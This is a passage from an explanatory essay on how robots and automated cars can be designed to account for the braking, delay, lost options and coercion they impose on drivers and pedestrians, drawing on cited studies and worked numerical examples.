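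A good way for the car to probe the driver's reaction is to move slowly when it is close to the merge point. If the car is 3 metres away and moving at 2 metres per second, it will arrive first, so the driver starts to brake. But the car has only 0.75 seconds before it can no longer stop, enough for one update of the filter. If it moves at 1 metre per second from 2 metres away, it will still arrive first, and it has 1.4 seconds to watch the driver, enough for two updates. At the same speed from 3 metres away, it gets no reaction because the driver expects to pass first.

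If the driver does not brake, the probing car stops, lets the driver pass and tries again with the next driver. A car that commits keeps going at 2 metres per second and enters the lane just in front of a driver who is closing at 3 metres per second. Neither car ever collides when drivers always yield.

Stopping does not always get a car out of danger. A car that stops with its nose in the other lane is still in the way, and on a busy road someone may hit it from behind. During a lane change, the car usually needs its old lane to stay free so that it can go back.

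Learning to probe also does not guarantee that the car will keep an escape open. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that their car is not guaranteed to avoid collisions, or even to stay still when every other action is dangerous. They suggest adding an overseer, a separate program that checks each action before the car carries it out. To keep an escape open, the overseer would have to block any action that would leave the car unable to stop or withdraw if the other driver kept going.

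Even a careful probe can burden people. A driver who brakes for a car that then backs off has braked needlessly, and a car that tries every gap in a queue may make several drivers do so before one lets it in.

### Are robots stuck only because they are timid?

If people know that a robot will always stop, they have little reason to let it through. So perhaps robots freeze just because they drive timidly, and people would make room for a bolder one.

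The cafeteria trial offers some support. Six people drove the same robot by remote control in 85 runs. They crossed faster than the automated planners at every crowd density and never needed an emergency stop. The crowd was evidently willing to let the slow, odd-looking robot through if somebody drove it well.

But timidity isn't the only reason people fail to make room. The robot's first design was so low and thin that hardly anyone noticed it in crowds denser than 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers gave it a tablet for a face, a sun hat, and extra camera arms that made it about as bulky as a human torso. They also found that people struggle to interpret a robot that has stopped completely, since it might be waiting or switched off. The cooperative robot was easier to understand because it kept turning on the spot while it looked for a way through. One person deliberately blocked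 it by staying in front of it as it turned, but he was playing.

Boldness also has limits. Above 0.8 people per square metre, even the human drivers found the robot extremely hard to steer through the crowd. In the merging simulations, the planner that assumed full cooperation was bold and fast but had many collisions.

More recent simulations suggest that an agent can reduce collisions without freezing more often. Wei and colleagues' retrained driving policy completed more tasks and had fewer collisions. In *Learning When to Adapt*, the robot that estimates how reactive people are collided or froze in at most 4.5 per cent of runs in a crowd that ignored it. Neither result comes from real traffic or a real crowd.

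## Charging for the effort imposed on others

A planner may predict correctly that a driver will yield, but how hard the driver has to brake makes no difference to its choice unless the designer puts a price on the braking. An effort cost does this. It compares how a person fares, given what the agent does, with how they would have fared in a baseline:

effort cost = C(person, given what the agent does) − C(person, in the baseline)

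C is the sum of whatever the designer thinks the person minds, such as delay, hard braking or a detour. The baseline is an imagined version of the same situation, for example one without the agent. Subtracting it penalizes the agent only for what it causes. For example, an automated car isn't penalized for the time a driver in the next lane loses behind a bus, because the driver would lose that time anyway.

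Few learned agents are trained with such a penalty. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey of robots trained by reinforcement learning, mainly lists penalties for collisions, coming too close, taking too long and breaking social norms. Some recent designs penalize something closer to effort but have no baseline. *CARGO* (2026) trains automated cars under a limit on a penalty that includes the time to collision with the vehicles in front and behind. Cutting in on a fast driver therefore counts against the car, but so does keeping a steady speed while a speeding driver comes up behind. In *SINRL* (2025), the robot loses points for any difference between its speed and that of each simulated person nearby, and loses more if it enters their personal space. A robot that stops to let someone past therefore loses points, although stopping may be just what the person wanted.

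### A price on forced braking

In the motorway merge, waiting loses the car 8 points, while cutting in 18 metres ahead makes an alert driver brake at 3.2 m/s². Suppose the driver always brakes in time, and the designer deducts p points for each m/s² of braking the car causes. The driver would not have braked otherwise, so the baseline is zero and cutting in loses the car 3.2p points. If p is above 2.5, that is more than 8 points, so the car does better to wait even though cutting in carries no risk of a collision.

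The table shows three merges at a price of 3 points. In each, the driver takes one second to react.

| Merge | Driver brakes at | Charge | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 metres ahead, steady speed | 3.2 m/s² | 9.6 points | wait |
| 18 metres ahead, accelerating at 1 m/s² | 1.3 m/s² | 3.9 points | merge |
| 72 metres ahead, steady speed | 0.5 m/s² | 1.5 points | merge |

The car now saves 5.7 points by accelerating to reduce the effort imposed on the driver behind. The penalty also differs between the 18-metre and 72-metre gaps, whereas the counterfactual collision check gave the same result for both when it covered the next ten seconds.

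The designer still needs the collision penalty. A driver who never looks up doesn't brake, so cutting in on that driver incurs no effort penalty. An agent penalized only for effort would do best to cut in on the least attentive drivers.

### The courteous car

Sun and colleagues put an effort cost into a planner and called it courtesy. Their car minimises

own cost + λ × max{ 0, driver's cost − driver's cost in the baseline }

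where λ sets how much the driver's inconvenience counts. Both costs cover safety, speed, comfort and progress towards a goal. Because of the max, the car pays for leaving the driver worse off than in the baseline but earns nothing for leaving them better off. Sun and colleagues base this on research showing that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. It also means that the car can't make up for rudeness at one moment with a favour at the next.

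In the three baselines, the automated car is not on the road, does whatever is best for the human driver, or carries on as it was, for instance at the same speed. All three gave the same result in the lane change and the left turn, because the human driver keeps going undisturbed under each baseline.

In the lane change, the car left a larger gap as λ rose, so the driver braked less and eventually could hold a constant speed. When both cars started slightly faster, the courteous car slowed down and merged behind. At the left turn, a selfish car turned across the path of a driver going straight, who had to brake. The courteous car waited in the middle of the junction until the driver had passed.

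The choice of baseline changed the courteous car's behavior when a human driver was turning right and the automated car was approaching from the left. If the baseline was an absent or helpful automated car, the driver could have turned at once, so the courteous car slowed down to let them go. If the baseline was an automated car that carried on, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the courteous car incurred no penalty for making them wait and went first.

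In the overtaking scene, the automated car's lane was blocked, so it had to use the lane of an oncoming driver. The selfish car pulled out and made the driver brake, while the courteous one waited. Sun and colleagues then added a third car behind the automated one. With λ high enough, the courteous car backed up to block the third car until the oncoming driver had passed. The courtesy term covered only the oncoming driver, so the automated car incurred no penalty for holding up the third car. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this behavior may not be practical on real roads. The result also shows that an agent can shift a burden to anyone the penalty doesn't cover.

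A planner like this needs the driver's costs, and in these simulations it had access to them. To find out whether people drive courteously, Sun and colleagues also learned costs from recordings, using inverse reinforcement learning. They took 153 left lane changes on a Californian motorway, fitted the costs to 100 and tested them on the other 53. The method assumes that the probability of a driver choosing a path falls exponentially as its cost rises, and finds the cost weights that make the recorded paths most likely. One version had weights for keeping to the speed limit, jerk, steering, reaching the target lane and closeness to other cars. A second version added a weight for courtesy. On the test set, its paths were closer to the real ones and left safer gaps for the driver behind.

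This suggests that people take account of the inconvenience they cause. The individual weights are less reliable. Both versions of the formula fixed the weight on reaching the target lane at 1, but adding courtesy cut the weight on keeping to the speed limit from about 20,800 to 196 and raised the weight on jerk from 580 to 67,000. So the same recordings can suggest that drivers strongly dislike losing speed or that they strongly dislike jerky movement, depending on whether the formula includes courtesy. A designer who used these weights to set the charge for a burden would get very different charges for the same delay. Sun and colleagues also warn that learned cost functions describe how people drive, which may not be how a car should drive.

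### One encounter, five baselines

A driver is waiting to turn out of a side street into a line of traffic. An automated car in the line keeps a steady speed and doesn't let the driver in. The driver pulls out after 12 seconds and takes another 12 to reach a point 150 metres up the road, for a total of 24 seconds.

Suppose that without the automated car, there would have been a gap in the line and the driver would have pulled out of the side street after 7 seconds. The wait would have been 2 seconds if the car had slowed to let the driver in, and 30 seconds if it had stopped across the mouth of the side street. At the speed limit of 15 metres per second, with nobody in the way, the 150 metres take 10 seconds. The charge below is the driver's delay in seconds relative to each baseline, with a minimum of zero.

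| Baseline | Driver's time in the baseline | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped where it blocks the street | 42 s | 0 |
| Agent carries on as before | 24 s | 0 |
| Agent absent | 19 s | 5 |
| Agent helps | 14 s | 10 |
| Traffic at the speed limit | 10 s | 14 |

The car does the same thing in every row, and the charge ranges from nothing to 14 seconds.

Carrying on as before is a natural baseline for a car with right of way, but Sun and colleagues reset the baseline at every time step. Once a car has begun to move into someone's lane, the new baseline includes both that movement and the driver's braking. A car could therefore push in gradually and incur only a small penalty.

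The speed-limit baseline has the opposite fault, since it penalizes the agent for delays it did not cause. *Socially Compatible Control Design of Automated Vehicle in Mixed Traffic* (Ozkan and Ma, 2021) penalizes a simulated car for the squared difference between the speed limit and the speed of the driver behind. The car is therefore penalized even when a slow lorry in front is holding everyone up.

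At the highest courtesy setting, the average distance between that driver and the automated car fell from 31.6 to 15.3 metres, and the time gap fell from 2.17 to 1.08 seconds. Ozkan and Ma count this as a benefit to traffic flow and suggest that a considerate car may earn the driver's trust. But the driver was a model fitted to someone's driving in a simulator, and the courtesy term measures only speed. A real driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react would have little margin at that distance if the car in front braked hard.

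When the baseline is the agent's absence, a car is penalized simply for taking up a place in the queue, but this need not make it timid. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data*, defined courtesy as changing the other driver's likely actions as little as possible from what they would be if the car were absent. In their simulation of a car joining a roundabout, the courteous version braked if it was behind or level with the other car and sped up to clear the way if it was ahead. On average, courteous encounters took 4.38 seconds, compared with 4.63 for selfish ones, and the cars stayed further apart.

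None of these baselines depends on who has priority, though people's behaviour seems to. Wang and colleagues also estimated how courteous human drivers were in 219 recorded roundabout encounters. Courtesy was the dominant motive 49 per cent of the time among drivers entering an American roundabout with stop signs, 31 per cent at another American roundabout with yield signs, and 14 per cent at a German one with yield signs. The last two figures come from only about 25 encounters each, and a driver who brakes for a stop sign may look courteous but only be obeying the law. Even so, copying a courtesy weight from one junction to another would be risky. A designer could instead choose the baseline by right of way, comparing the agent with a helpful one when the other person has priority and with one that carries on when the agent has priority.

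### A robot that tries not to change people's paths

Hirose, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *SACSoN*, applied the idea to a small wheeled robot in office corridors, with a stopped robot as the baseline. The charge is

average over 8 steps of | pedestrian's position if the robot stops − pedestrian's position given the robot's plan |²

A neural network forecasts both positions from the recent movements of the robot and the pedestrian and a future path for the robot. It runs once with the robot's planned path and once with the robot standing still. Training then works backwards through the network to find how a small change in the robot's velocity would alter the forecast, and adjusts the policy to reduce the penalty.

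The forecasts depend on examples of people reacting to a robot, so Hirose and colleagues recorded 75 hours of driving with more than 4,000 encounters. For half of the data, the robot had an extra objective that drew it towards people. They trained one policy on each half and compared both with an earlier policy that had no terms for pedestrians' paths or personal space. Each policy made 15 real-world runs of 13 to 38 metres.

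| Policy | Reached the goal | Collisions with pedestrians | Time in personal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the new terms | 80% | 20 | 85.2 s |
| New terms, ordinary data | 67% | 8 | 84.9 s |
| New terms, data rich in encounters | 100% | 1 | 57.6 s |

A run continued after a collision, so one run could include several. In a separate test, 17 people, mostly students, walked around the robot under each policy without knowing which was running. They rated each policy from 0 to 4 on four questions, and the policy in the bottom row had the highest average on all four.

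These improvements are large, but the path term may not have caused them. Hirose and colleagues also added a term that penalises the robot for planning to come within 0.7 metres of a pedestrian, measured between centres. That term alone might have prevented most of the collisions. They did not report a policy trained with only one of the two terms. They also did not measure how far people strayed from their paths in the tests, which is the burden the path term is meant to reduce.

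The path term also penalizes changes that help. Suppose the robot is standing in the middle of a corridor and someone walks towards it. If it stays there, they have to step round it, so the baseline path bends. If it moves to the wall, they can walk straight on, but the term penalizes the robot because their path now differs from the baseline. The personal-space term may outweigh this penalty. Sun and colleagues' formula would not impose it at all, because that formula penalizes the robot only for making someone worse off.

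A stopped robot can bother people even when it is out of the way. In *Empirical Pedestrian Safety Assessment in a Mobile Robot* (2026), some participants interpreted a robot's stop as hesitation and reported more discomfort.

### When the model of people is wrong

A penalty for imposed effort can be only as accurate as the predictions of what people will do and what they mind. The better SACSoN policy used forecasts with a mean squared error only 13 per cent lower than the other policy's, yet it collided with a pedestrian once rather than eight times. The policies also learned from different driving data, so the forecasts may not account for the whole difference in collisions.

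Simulated drivers can also distort the penalty. In the 72-metre merge, the Intelligent Driver Model, with the settings used earlier and a driver already at their preferred speed, starts by braking at 2.9 m/s² instead of 0.5. At 3 points per m/s² of peak braking, a car in training would lose 8.8 points for this merge instead of 1.5. Since it loses 8 points for waiting, it would learn to turn down a merge that would hardly inconvenience anyone.

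The opposite error, predicting too little effort, is more worrying. SACSoN's forecaster takes the robot's plan as an input, much like the driving predictors that Tang and colleagues found to overestimate yielding. If it has learned that people move early and smoothly whenever a robot approaches, it will predict little effort even where a real person would have to jump aside.

Such forecasts are hard to check because nobody can observe the same encounter with two different robots. *A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions* (2026) edited videos to show a robot behaving differently, then asked people to judge it. The researchers could not predict how the pedestrians would have responded to the new behaviour, so they left the pedestrians' movements unchanged. Calculating an effort cost requires that prediction at every step. A designer can at least try several models of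 people. *PopNavShift* (2026) did this for navigation tests and found that the main pattern held, but some controllers changed rank.

### Fright and other burdens that movement does not show

A designer who measures effort only from pedestrians' paths will assign none to someone who keeps walking straight while a robot rushes past. In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), the speed of a remote-controlled robot travelling at 2.8 metres per second made walkers uncomfortable, although their overall comfort ratings stayed fairly high. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which the closest distance between robot and person was not enough to measure comfort.

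Smooth movement alone doesn't show how a robot affects the people around it either. *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (2026) compared a robot that kept a fixed margin around people with one that adjusted the margin to how attentive they were. The two moved about equally smoothly, but participants responded to them differently. The researchers attribute the difference to how consistently and clearly the robot moved away.

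A designer could ask people to rate encounters with robots and fit the penalties to their ratings, with a separate penalty for speed near people. But ratings from volunteers who know they are about to meet a robot probably understate how much it would startle someone who didn't expect it. Penalties on movement also leave out lost options, such as a shortcut that someone stops taking because robots use it.

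### Small delays to many people

SACSoN penalises the robot only for its effect on the nearest moving pedestrian. If ten people shorten their stride to let it through, only one of them counts. Adding up the penalties for everyone would help, but because each deviation is squared, the total would still favour spreading the burden. Pushing one person a metre off course would carry the same penalty as pushing a hundred people ten centimetres each. That may be the right trade-off, but the designer should choose it deliberately.

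For delays, a simple sum is the obvious choice. Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, used one to train automated cars to choose routes through a city. Each car's reward is

− own travel time − β × Σ (travel time of another vehicle − its travel time with this car removed)

where the sum covers every other vehicle. To compute it, Psarou and colleagues rerun the day's traffic without the car and keep everyone else's route and departure time the same. This resembles the difference rewards that researchers use to work out how much each member of a team contributes.

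The test used a simulated network of Ingolstadt, Germany, with 1,035 vehicles, 40 per cent of them automated. When the automated cars optimised only their own travel time, human drivers' trips became 1.66 per cent longer than before the cars arrived. With β at 0.1, the increase was 1.06 per cent. This did not slow the automated cars, and the average trip across all vehicles became 0.88 per cent shorter instead of 0.50 per cent.

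Raising β to 0.2 helped human drivers by only another 0.1 percentage points and reduced the overall improvement by about 0.5 points, which left overall traffic slightly worse off than with no charge. The overall figures vary by about 0.4 points between the three training runs, so the comparison with no charge is uncertain. But economists would normally set β at 1, so that the charge covers all the delay each car causes, and it is surprising that much smaller values do harm. One possible reason is noise. Removing a car from a simulation can slightly shift many other arrival times, and the sum of a thousand small shifts may hide the delay the car really caused.

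The sum also allows gains to cancel losses. If a car delays one driver by a minute and saves sixty others a second each, it is charged nothing. Applying Sun and colleagues' max to each driver separately would prevent this, but it would also charge the car for random shifts, because the negative ones would no longer offset the positive ones.

Computing the charge for about 414 cars over 10,000 simulated days takes more than four million extra simulations. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima* (2025), which tested the same kind of reward earlier, also lists the amount of computation as a limitation. Psarou and colleagues found that charging only the 40 per cent of automated cars with the most influence on traffic kept about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers. This took about 40 per cent fewer extra simulations, even counting those needed to find the influential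 cars. When they charged only the top 10 per cent, those cars were 0.18 per cent slower than the human drivers they had replaced, while the uncharged automated cars were 4.21 per cent faster. A company that applied the charge to its cars while its competitors did not might face the same disadvantage.

### Avoiding the charge by not moving

If the baseline is a stopped robot, a robot that never moves has an effort penalty of zero, even if it is standing in a doorway. Using an absent robot as the baseline fixes this, because the robot is then penalized for everyone who has to wait or squeeze past. But a robot parked in an empty corner still gets no penalty, so its reward also has to make getting somewhere worthwhile.

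*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) rewards a robot for making progress and for yielding when a pedestrian crosses its path, so the robot gains nothing by waiting in an empty corridor. The penalty for a collision is largest if the robot could have yielded and kept advancing, and smaller if it could not have done both.

In the merge, the braking penalty p can be too high as well as too low. Suppose the run ends after ten gaps, all as tight as the first, and the car loses 8 points for each one it passes up. It then loses 80 points if it never merges and 3.2p if it forces its way into the first gap. If p is above 25, the car scores higher by staying in the slip lane until the run ends. If p is between 2.5 and 25, it waits when the next gap won't require anyone to brake and merges at once when no better gap is coming.

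## When making people yield becomes coercion

Suppose one driver brakes at 3.2 m/s² to wave a car in, and another brakes just as hard to avoid hitting a car that has cut in. Both lose the same amount of time, but only the second has grounds to complain, because that driver had no safe alternative to braking.

### Four reasons to yield

One way to separate the reasons people yield is to ask what would happen if they refused.

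| Why the person yields | Example | If the person refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | A driver in a queue leaves a gap for a car at the side | The car waits |
| A rule | A driver stops at a stop line for traffic on the main road | The driver breaks the rule and may crash |
| A request | A robot stops, beeps and waits for someone to move | The robot keeps waiting or goes round |
| No safe alternative | A driver brakes for a car that has just cut in | The cars collide |

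Whether making someone yield is coercive depends on whether they were entitled to keep going, as well as on how dangerous it is to refuse. It is dangerous for a driver at a stop line to refuse to yield, but drivers on the main road don't wrong that driver, because they have the right of way.

### Worse off than what?

Philosophers tend to start with a robber who demands a wallet at gunpoint. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* traces most of the recent debate to a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. Nozick calls a proposal a threat if refusing it leaves someone worse off than they would normally have been. The robber's demand is a threat because anyone who refuses it risks being shot, when normally they could have kept their wallet unharmed.

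As with an effort cost, the answer depends on the baseline. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick's choice of baseline. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Frankfurt prefers a "subtraction baseline", which removes the proposer's own contribution. It resembles the baseline in which the agent is absent.

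Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book is the best-known argument for a moralised baseline, which is set by what the person is entitled to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, he also thought several baselines were useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue.

Entitlement seems the best baseline for judging a trained agent, because the agent can change what is normal. If automated cars force every merge at one junction for a year, drivers there will come to expect it, and the next forced merge will leave nobody worse off than usual. The subtraction baseline is too strict, because it compares each merge with what would have happened if the merging car were absent. Even a considerate merge then leaves the driver behind slightly worse off, since that driver has to make room.

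On the motorway, the driver behind has priority over a car entering the lane. A car that cuts in 18 metres ahead forces that driver to brake at 3.2 m/s² or crash, and both are worse than what the driver was entitled to. A car that enters 72 metres ahead requires the driver to slow down at only 0.5 m/s², and priority hardly includes a right never to ease off the accelerator. Where two lanes narrow into one and the rules require drivers to take turns, a car that takes its turn at a matching speed does not coerce the driver behind, even if that driver wanted to go first.

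A crowd is harder to judge because a station concourse has no right of way. Pedestrians there can't insist on a straight path, but they can expect machines not to run into them. If a slow robot reliably stops for people, those who step around it do so out of courtesy. But the robots that Yao and colleagues trained in a reactive crowd hit someone in half of all runs when people did not react, so many of the people in their way had to move or be hit.

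A robot that bluffs by swerving only at the last moment can still coerce people, even if it never hits those who stand their ground. A pedestrian who cannot know that the robot will swerve has to decide as if it won't, just as a robbery victim who cannot know that a gun is unloaded has to treat it as loaded. A test for coercion therefore has to consider what the person could reasonably believe when they had to act.

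Nozick's theory of coercion does not fit traffic perfectly. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* explains that, on his account, coercion involves a proposal and occurs only if the person gives in. A car edging towards a gap makes a kind of proposal, but once it has committed, the other driver has no terms to accept or reject, so the merge is closer to a shove than to a threat. A driver who fails to brake and is hit has not been coerced on this account, so a penalty for coercion could not replace the penalty for collisions.

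Calling a merge coercive may also be circular. If the driver had priority, the merging car broke a rule, and the word "coercion" may add nothing. But priority rules determine who goes first, and often don't specify how small a gap is too small. Asking what choices the driver had left helps to judge that.

### Can a policy coerce without meaning to?

If coercion requires intent, it is hard to see how a policy trained without a model of other drivers could coerce anyone. A robber intends the victim to hand over the wallet, but such a policy may not even predict that the driver behind will brake, let alone intend it.

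The objection is weaker for a planner like the one by Sadigh and colleagues, which may choose a plan because it predicts that the driver will slow down. This may not be intent in the human sense, but the planner does select an action for its effect on someone else's behaviour.

Theories of coercion differ on how much the coercer matters. *Of Theories of Coercion* calls an account "coercee-focused" if it explains coercion by how the victim's situation changes, and puts most work since Nozick's essay in this category. These accounts give less weight to the coercer's state of mind, though they still typically start from someone who makes a demand and a threat.

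One reply to the objection is that even if the policy has no intentions, the designer who chose its objective does. This has some force because the result is foreseeable, which is why Liu and colleagues hid their robot from simulated pedestrians. But a designer who foresees that some drivers will have to brake is not using a threat to make them brake. The fault looks more like recklessness, as when a haulage firm sends out lorries with worn brakes. Someone is therefore answerable for the forced merge, but this does not show that the merge is coercion.

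Another reply is that the driver loses the same options whatever went on inside the car. That is true, but losing options isn't enough for coercion, since a tree that falls across the road also removes options without coercing anyone.

The objection is probably right that "coercion" is the wrong word, at least for policies that don't predict people's reactions. But that gives designers no reason to ignore the options people lose. Unlike a falling tree, a policy will behave differently if taking away people's options reduces its reward.

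### Counting the moves a person has left

To charge for lost options, a designer has to count them. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, proposed a simple way to do it:

reduction = (N₀ − N) / N₀

N is the number of moves the person can make without a collision, given what the agent does. N₀ is the number they would have if the agent made its expected move, which George and colleagues call the *move de rigueur*. A score of 1 means the agent has left the person no safe move, and a negative score means it has made room for them.

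In one of their examples, two agents, here called a robot and a pedestrian, stand in a narrow lane of square cells with one empty cell between them. Each can stay put or move up to four cells. If the robot stays put, the pedestrian has six safe moves: one cell towards the robot, standing still, or one to four cells away. If the robot moves one cell closer, five of these remain, and the score is 1/6, or 0.17. If it backs off by one cell, the pedestrian has seven safe moves and the score is −0.17.

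These scores rest on the assumption that the robot ought to stand still. If everyone in the lane were instead expected to keep moving at two cells per turn, as on a one-way street, the robot's expected move would leave the pedestrian only four safe moves. Advancing by one cell would then score −0.25 and count as considerate. Somebody therefore has to choose the expected move, which has the same role here as entitlement has in Wertheimer's account.

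Now suppose the robot should stand still but moves two cells closer. The pedestrian has four safe moves, and the score is 0.33, twice the score for moving one cell. But the pedestrian can no longer stand still safely and has to get out of the way. The formula gives standing still the same weight as each of the other five moves. A designer worried about coercion could give extra weight to the option of carrying on as before, or record separately whether the agent has removed that option.

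George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025) extended the measure from cells to open space in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*. They treat a move as an acceleration in any direction, up to a maximum. They divide the possible accelerations into small patches, discard each patch that could lead to a collision and add up the area of the rest. In their example, a robot that makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path removes 30 per cent of the pedestrian's options. The pedestrian slows down, which gives the robot 10 per cent more options.

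The measure captures some burdens that braking and delay don't. In another example, an agent speeds up behind another that is pulling away. The agent in front doesn't brake or lose any time, so its effort, if calculated from braking and delay, would be zero. But it can no longer slow down safely, and it has lost half its options. The measure also gives a score of 0.2 to an agent that accelerates past another when their paths never cross and the time to collision is undefined.

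It can also show that going slower is not always more polite. When two agents' paths cross, one that slows down may stay in the other's way for longer. In George and colleagues' example, slowing down scores 0.1 and speeding up scores −0.2.

A designer would still need to add a penalty for effort, because the count gives a violent swerve the same weight as a gentle one, and a pedestrian with plenty of safe moves may dislike all of them. The computation in the 2023 version also grows exponentially with the number of agents, so George and colleagues suggest training a faster model to approximate the scores.

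The measure has a more troubling gap when several agents close in on someone at once. If two robots drive at a person from opposite sides, replacing either one's action with its expected move changes nothing, because the other still hits the person. Each robot therefore scores zero, although together they have removed every safe move. If each robot in a fleet is penalized only for its own score, the fleet could box someone in without penalty.

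George, Guenov and colleagues (2026) close this gap in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* by replacing the actions of a whole group at once. They analyse a robot that cuts across the paths of seven pedestrians. The robot alone removes options from three of them. It affects the other four only in combination with another pedestrian who blocks the same moves, so a penalty based on the robot's individual score would miss more than half of the people affected.

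### Measuring what a person can still achieve

Having fewer safe moves over the next second may not matter much if a person can still get wherever they want to go. Conversely, a robot parked in front of a lift blocks few steps but may keep someone from reaching their floor. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure the loss by the goals a person can attain. Their agent does not need to know which goal the person has. For each possible goal g, it estimates C(g), the probability that the person would attain g if they tried, reduced a little for delay. The person's power is then

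power = log₂ Σ C(g)²

where the sum covers all the possible goals. (The exponent can be any number above 1, but they argue that 2 is a natural choice.) The unit is the bit, and someone who can choose freely between k certain outcomes has log₂ k bits.

Ignoring delay and all other goals, a traveller who can reach any of four station exits has 2 bits. If a robot blocks one exit, the traveller has log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the robot roams in front of two exits, letting the traveller through each only half the time, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5, which gives 1.32 bits. By this measure, an unpredictable robot at two exits does more harm than one that reliably blocks a single exit. Measurements of braking and delay would not show this harm if the traveller happened to leave by a clear exit.

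So far this is theory. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from conditions they think a measure of power should satisfy, and work out its consequences in simplified situations. Applying it to a crowd would require a model of where everyone might want to go and how they would try to get there. Such a model may be feasible for a simulator with a few exits, but probably not for a street.

### A robot that learned to beep

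Between waiting for a gap and forcing one, an agent can ask. Nishimura and Yonetani's robot, L2B, learned when to do this. At each step it chooses a direction and whether to beep, or else stands still. Its reward has these parts:

- up to 1 point for reaching the goal, falling to 0.9 as the time limit approaches
- −0.25 for a collision
- −0.2 × (1 − d) for a beep when the nearest person is d metres away and d is below 1
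- −0.5 × (0.2 − d) for coming within 0.2 metres of someone without beeping

The robot therefore loses 0.1 points for beeping at someone half a metre away. The deduction depends only on the nearest person, so the robot loses no more for beeping at six people within a metre than for beeping at the closest one alone.

Nishimura and Yonetani justify the deduction by describing navigation as a social dilemma, in which each side does best by exploiting the other but both do badly if both try. If the robot and the crowd make room for each other, both travel reasonably well. A robot that always gives way is slow, while one that keeps clearing its path is faster until the crowd is too tightly packed for anyone to move aside, and then collisions follow.

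The dilemma is one-sided, however, because the simulated crowd follows a fixed rule and receives no reward, so it can't retaliate or refuse. The robot's reward includes a small deduction to represent the crowd's interests. Only the floor space people have left limits how far the robot can exploit them.

The researchers compared L2B with Chen and colleagues' learned robot, which can't beep, in 500 test cases for each crowd size.

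| Pedestrians | Success, with beep | Success, without | Collisions, with beep | Collisions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 92.2% | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| 15 | 88.0% | 77.8% | 11.8% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 90.6% | 70.0% | 9.4% | 18.4% |

On average, the beeping robot succeeded in 91.7 per cent of runs and the silent one in 84.1 per cent. Nearly all of the difference came from runs when the silent robot ran out of time. Average collision rates were almost identical, at 7.9 and 8.1 per cent, but these averages hide a near doubling of collisions with 10 and 15 pedestrians. More beeping was not always better. L2B beeped more often as the crowd grew from 5 to 15 people, but less often with 20. With 20 people, a smaller deduction for beeping also lowered its success rate.

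### Is a beep a request?

A request leaves the other person free to say no. In Nishimura and Yonetani's simulator, everyone within a metre of a beep immediately heads directly away from the robot. This rule simplifies a model of people fleeing from a threat in a panic. During training, therefore, a beep works like a command that everyone obeys.

On a real pavement, someone will eventually ignore the beep, and the robot's training never covered that. If the robot then stops or goes round them, the beep was a request, but if it keeps rolling, the beep was a warning and the person has to move. The beep sounds the same in both cases and removes none of the person's safe moves, so George and colleagues' measure would score the beep itself as zero.

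People also need to know beforehand that they can refuse. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) models this with an agent that can make binding commitments. People in the model plan for the worst action the agent has not ruled out. A cautious pedestrian will therefore get out of a beeping robot's way unless the robot has credibly committed to stopping, in which case the pedestrian can stay put. A designer could approximate this commitment by making the robot always stop before it beeps, so that people learn what to expect. Training the robot among simulated people who sometimes refuse would also help.

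Even a genuine request is a burden if a robot makes it hundreds of times a day, and some people will move because they feel awkward staying put. This is pressure, but it is not coercion as long as people who refuse lose nothing they were entitled to.

### People who cannot step aside quickly

A deaf pedestrian can't hear a beep, and many people who use a walking frame or push a pram can't suddenly sidestep. The measures above can miss these differences. George and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that every agent has the same range of moves. The lane example shows what happens when one person can move only one cell at a time while another can move four.

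| Robot moves closer by | Safe moves, quick person | Options lost | Safe moves, slow person | Options lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cells | 6 | 0% | 3 | 0% |
| 1 cell | 5 | 17% | 2 | 33% |
| 2 cells | 4 | 33% | 1 | 67% |
| 3 cells | 3 | 50% | 0 | 100% |

When the robot moves three cells, the quick person still has three ways out and the slow person has none. A measure that assumed both could move four cells would record a 50 per cent loss for each. The error comes from that assumption, since the formula gives the right answer once each person has a realistic range of moves.

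An average collision rate can hide the risk to people who are slow to get out of the way. Suppose a robot heads straight at someone in 10 per cent of encounters and gives them two seconds to get clear. If 98 per cent of people need one second and 2 per cent need three, the robot hits someone in 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2 per cent, of encounters, which is within a limit of 0.5 per cent. But the slower people are hit in 10 per cent of their encounters, twenty times the limit.

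Tests may not reveal the problem if the volunteers are young and mobile. Most of the 17 people who rated Hirose and colleagues' office robot were students.

How a designer combines different people's scores also matters. Suppose a robot can pass either ten quick people, who each lose 17 per cent of their options, or one slow person, who loses all of them. The losses add up to about 1.7 on the first route and 1 on the second. A robot that minimises the total, or the average over all eleven people, therefore takes the second route and leaves the slow person with no options, while a robot that minimises the largest individual loss goes past the ten. In a simulated tangle of eight agents, George and colleagues found that averaging the scores and minimising the worst one can lead to very different actions.

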